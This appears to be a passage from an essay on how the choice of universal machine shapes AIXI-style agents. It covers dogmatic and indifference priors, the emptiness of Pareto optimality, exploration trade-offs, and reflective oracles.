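Leaving is worth at most about 0.01 in total, so the robot stays. The weights never change, because both columns give the same probability to everything the robot sees at the station. Its forecasts there are as good as those of an agent with the ordinary prior. In general, the agent follows its dogma as long as the policy's expected reward under the ordinary mixture stays above $\varepsilon$.

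The invariance theorem holds here but doesn't help the robot. The dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary one. For the ordinary machine to run the dogmatic one, the compiler has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$. That description is short if the policy is as simple as "do nothing". A dogmatic machine can therefore pass the test of having a short compiler, even though Leike and Hutter think we should regard it as unnatural.

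The dogma can even spoil a pure prediction task when an agent makes the predictions. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly. If it follows a dogma that gets only every third bit right, its average reward is 1/3 per bit, less than it would get by guessing at random. The agent's mixture may forecast the bits well, but the agent won't act on those forecasts because it expects punishment for departing from the dogma.

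Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior* for an agent with a fixed lifetime. For a lifetime of one step with two possible actions, the universal machine reads an extra bit at the start of each program and swaps the actions if that bit is 1. Every program that rewards action 0 then has a counterpart of the same length that rewards action 1, so the two actions have the same value and either is optimal. For a longer lifetime, the machine reads one such bit for every step.

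These constructions undermine several claims that AIXI is optimal:

| Claim | What Leike and Hutter show |
| --- | --- |
| AIXI gets the highest score on Legg's measure of intelligence | An AIXI built on a different machine can score close to the minimum, and for some machines "do nothing" scores close to the maximum |
| No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one (*Pareto optimality*) | This is true of every policy |
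| AIXI learns the value of its own policy | This holds on every machine, but only along the path AIXI takes |

Every policy is Pareto optimal, and the proof is short. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Another environment reproduces that history, then rewards the given policy forever and gives the rival nothing. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't Pareto dominate the given policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", with no remaining optimality property that is both substantial and independent of the machine.

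A smaller class of environments doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the dogmatic prior to classes that don't contain the mixture itself, by pairing each environment with a much more heavily weighted variant that punishes the agent. Leike and Hutter name one important exception. If the environment is fully observable, every state remains reachable and the agent looks further and further ahead, then the agent can recover from any mistake and its behaviour becomes optimal.

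Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that does this. Whichever universal machine is chosen, its value approaches, on average over time, the best available from its current situation. But an agent can meet that standard by walking into a trap, where even the best policy may earn almost nothing. BayesExp also has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The added exploration therefore reduces the influence of the prior but also removes some of the agent's protection against real dangers.

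### Oracles and similar agents

Embedded versions of AIXI introduce further choices. A reflective oracle lets an agent reason about others like it, but there are many reflective oracles, and they can give different answers about what the same program does. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An oracle that always answers yes would be correct, because the program would then always output 1. An oracle that always answers no, or answers by tossing a fair coin, would also be correct. The program's code doesn't determine which of these ways the oracle answers.

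The same freedom can affect how agents treat each other. Suppose each of two drivers takes the side of the road on which the other is more likely to drive. A reflective oracle can have both drive on the left, both on the right, or both decide by coin toss, so it sets a convention that the drivers never agreed on. Oracles also differ in how they divide the probability left over when a program fails to produce output. Kusum therefore fixes one oracle before defining the class of hypotheses and the predictor.

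The invariance theorem doesn't cover the choice of reflective oracle, because it applies only to machines that can simulate each other, and a program with access to one oracle may be unable to simulate another. The choice matters little in the long run if an ordinary program generates the world. But if the world contains agents that consult the oracle, changing the oracle can change what they do.

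Reflective oracles don't remove dogmatic priors either, because the same construction still works. The reflective mixture belongs to its own class, so a program with the oracle can copy the mixture's percepts until the agent deviates from a policy and then give zero reward.

The prior also determines how strongly an agent expects others to resemble it. The link that Meulemans and colleagues found between policies and environments exists on every machine, but its strength depends on the machine. Describing a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ jointly as $\lambda$ saves roughly $K(\pi) + K(\nu) - K(\lambda)$ bits. If the compilers that translate between two machines are 100 bits long, each of these three lengths can change by up to 100 bits, so the saving can change by up to 300. Two agents that share a 1,000-bit program would stay strongly linked, but a joint description that saves 50 bits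 on one machine could be longer than the separate descriptions on another.

The link can affect what an agent does as well as what it predicts. For example, it can determine whether the agent cooperates with a near-copy in a prisoner's dilemma. Experience may not correct the link. If one of two robots from the same factory never waves, it won't find out whether the other tends to wave when it does.

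### A prior and a place

The observer's location determines which data a theory has to predict, while the choice of machine determines how much weight each explanation of those data gets. The two can vary independently, since two people in different places can use the same machine, and one person can evaluate the same record on two machines. They are easy to confuse because both make a theory's predictions depend on whose theory it is.

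A machine can still contain information about a location. Hutter estimated that picking out one person from everyone in the universe takes about 111 bits. A machine with that person's coordinates built in could do it with almost none, giving a theory centred on that person an advantage of up to 111 bits. The bias would show up in the compiler, since an ordinary machine would need about 111 extra bits to simulate the biased one.

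Neither dependence requires a Cartesian split. An observer's location belongs to sense 4, the single stream of data, but it is a place within the world. Choosing a machine doesn't put the predictor outside the world or create a channel between the two. A physical predictor's prior is built into its hardware and software, and a complete model of the world could describe how its designers chose that prior. But that description wouldn't justify the prior, and anyone learning the model from data would need a prior of their own.

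Choosing a universal machine brings back a subject in the ordinary Bayesian sense, someone whose assumptions come before the evidence. Making the predictor part of the world doesn't remove those assumptions. Their influence on a predictor in a computable world fades as data arrive, but their influence on an agent can become permanent, because the agent's choices determine which of its assumptions it ever tests.
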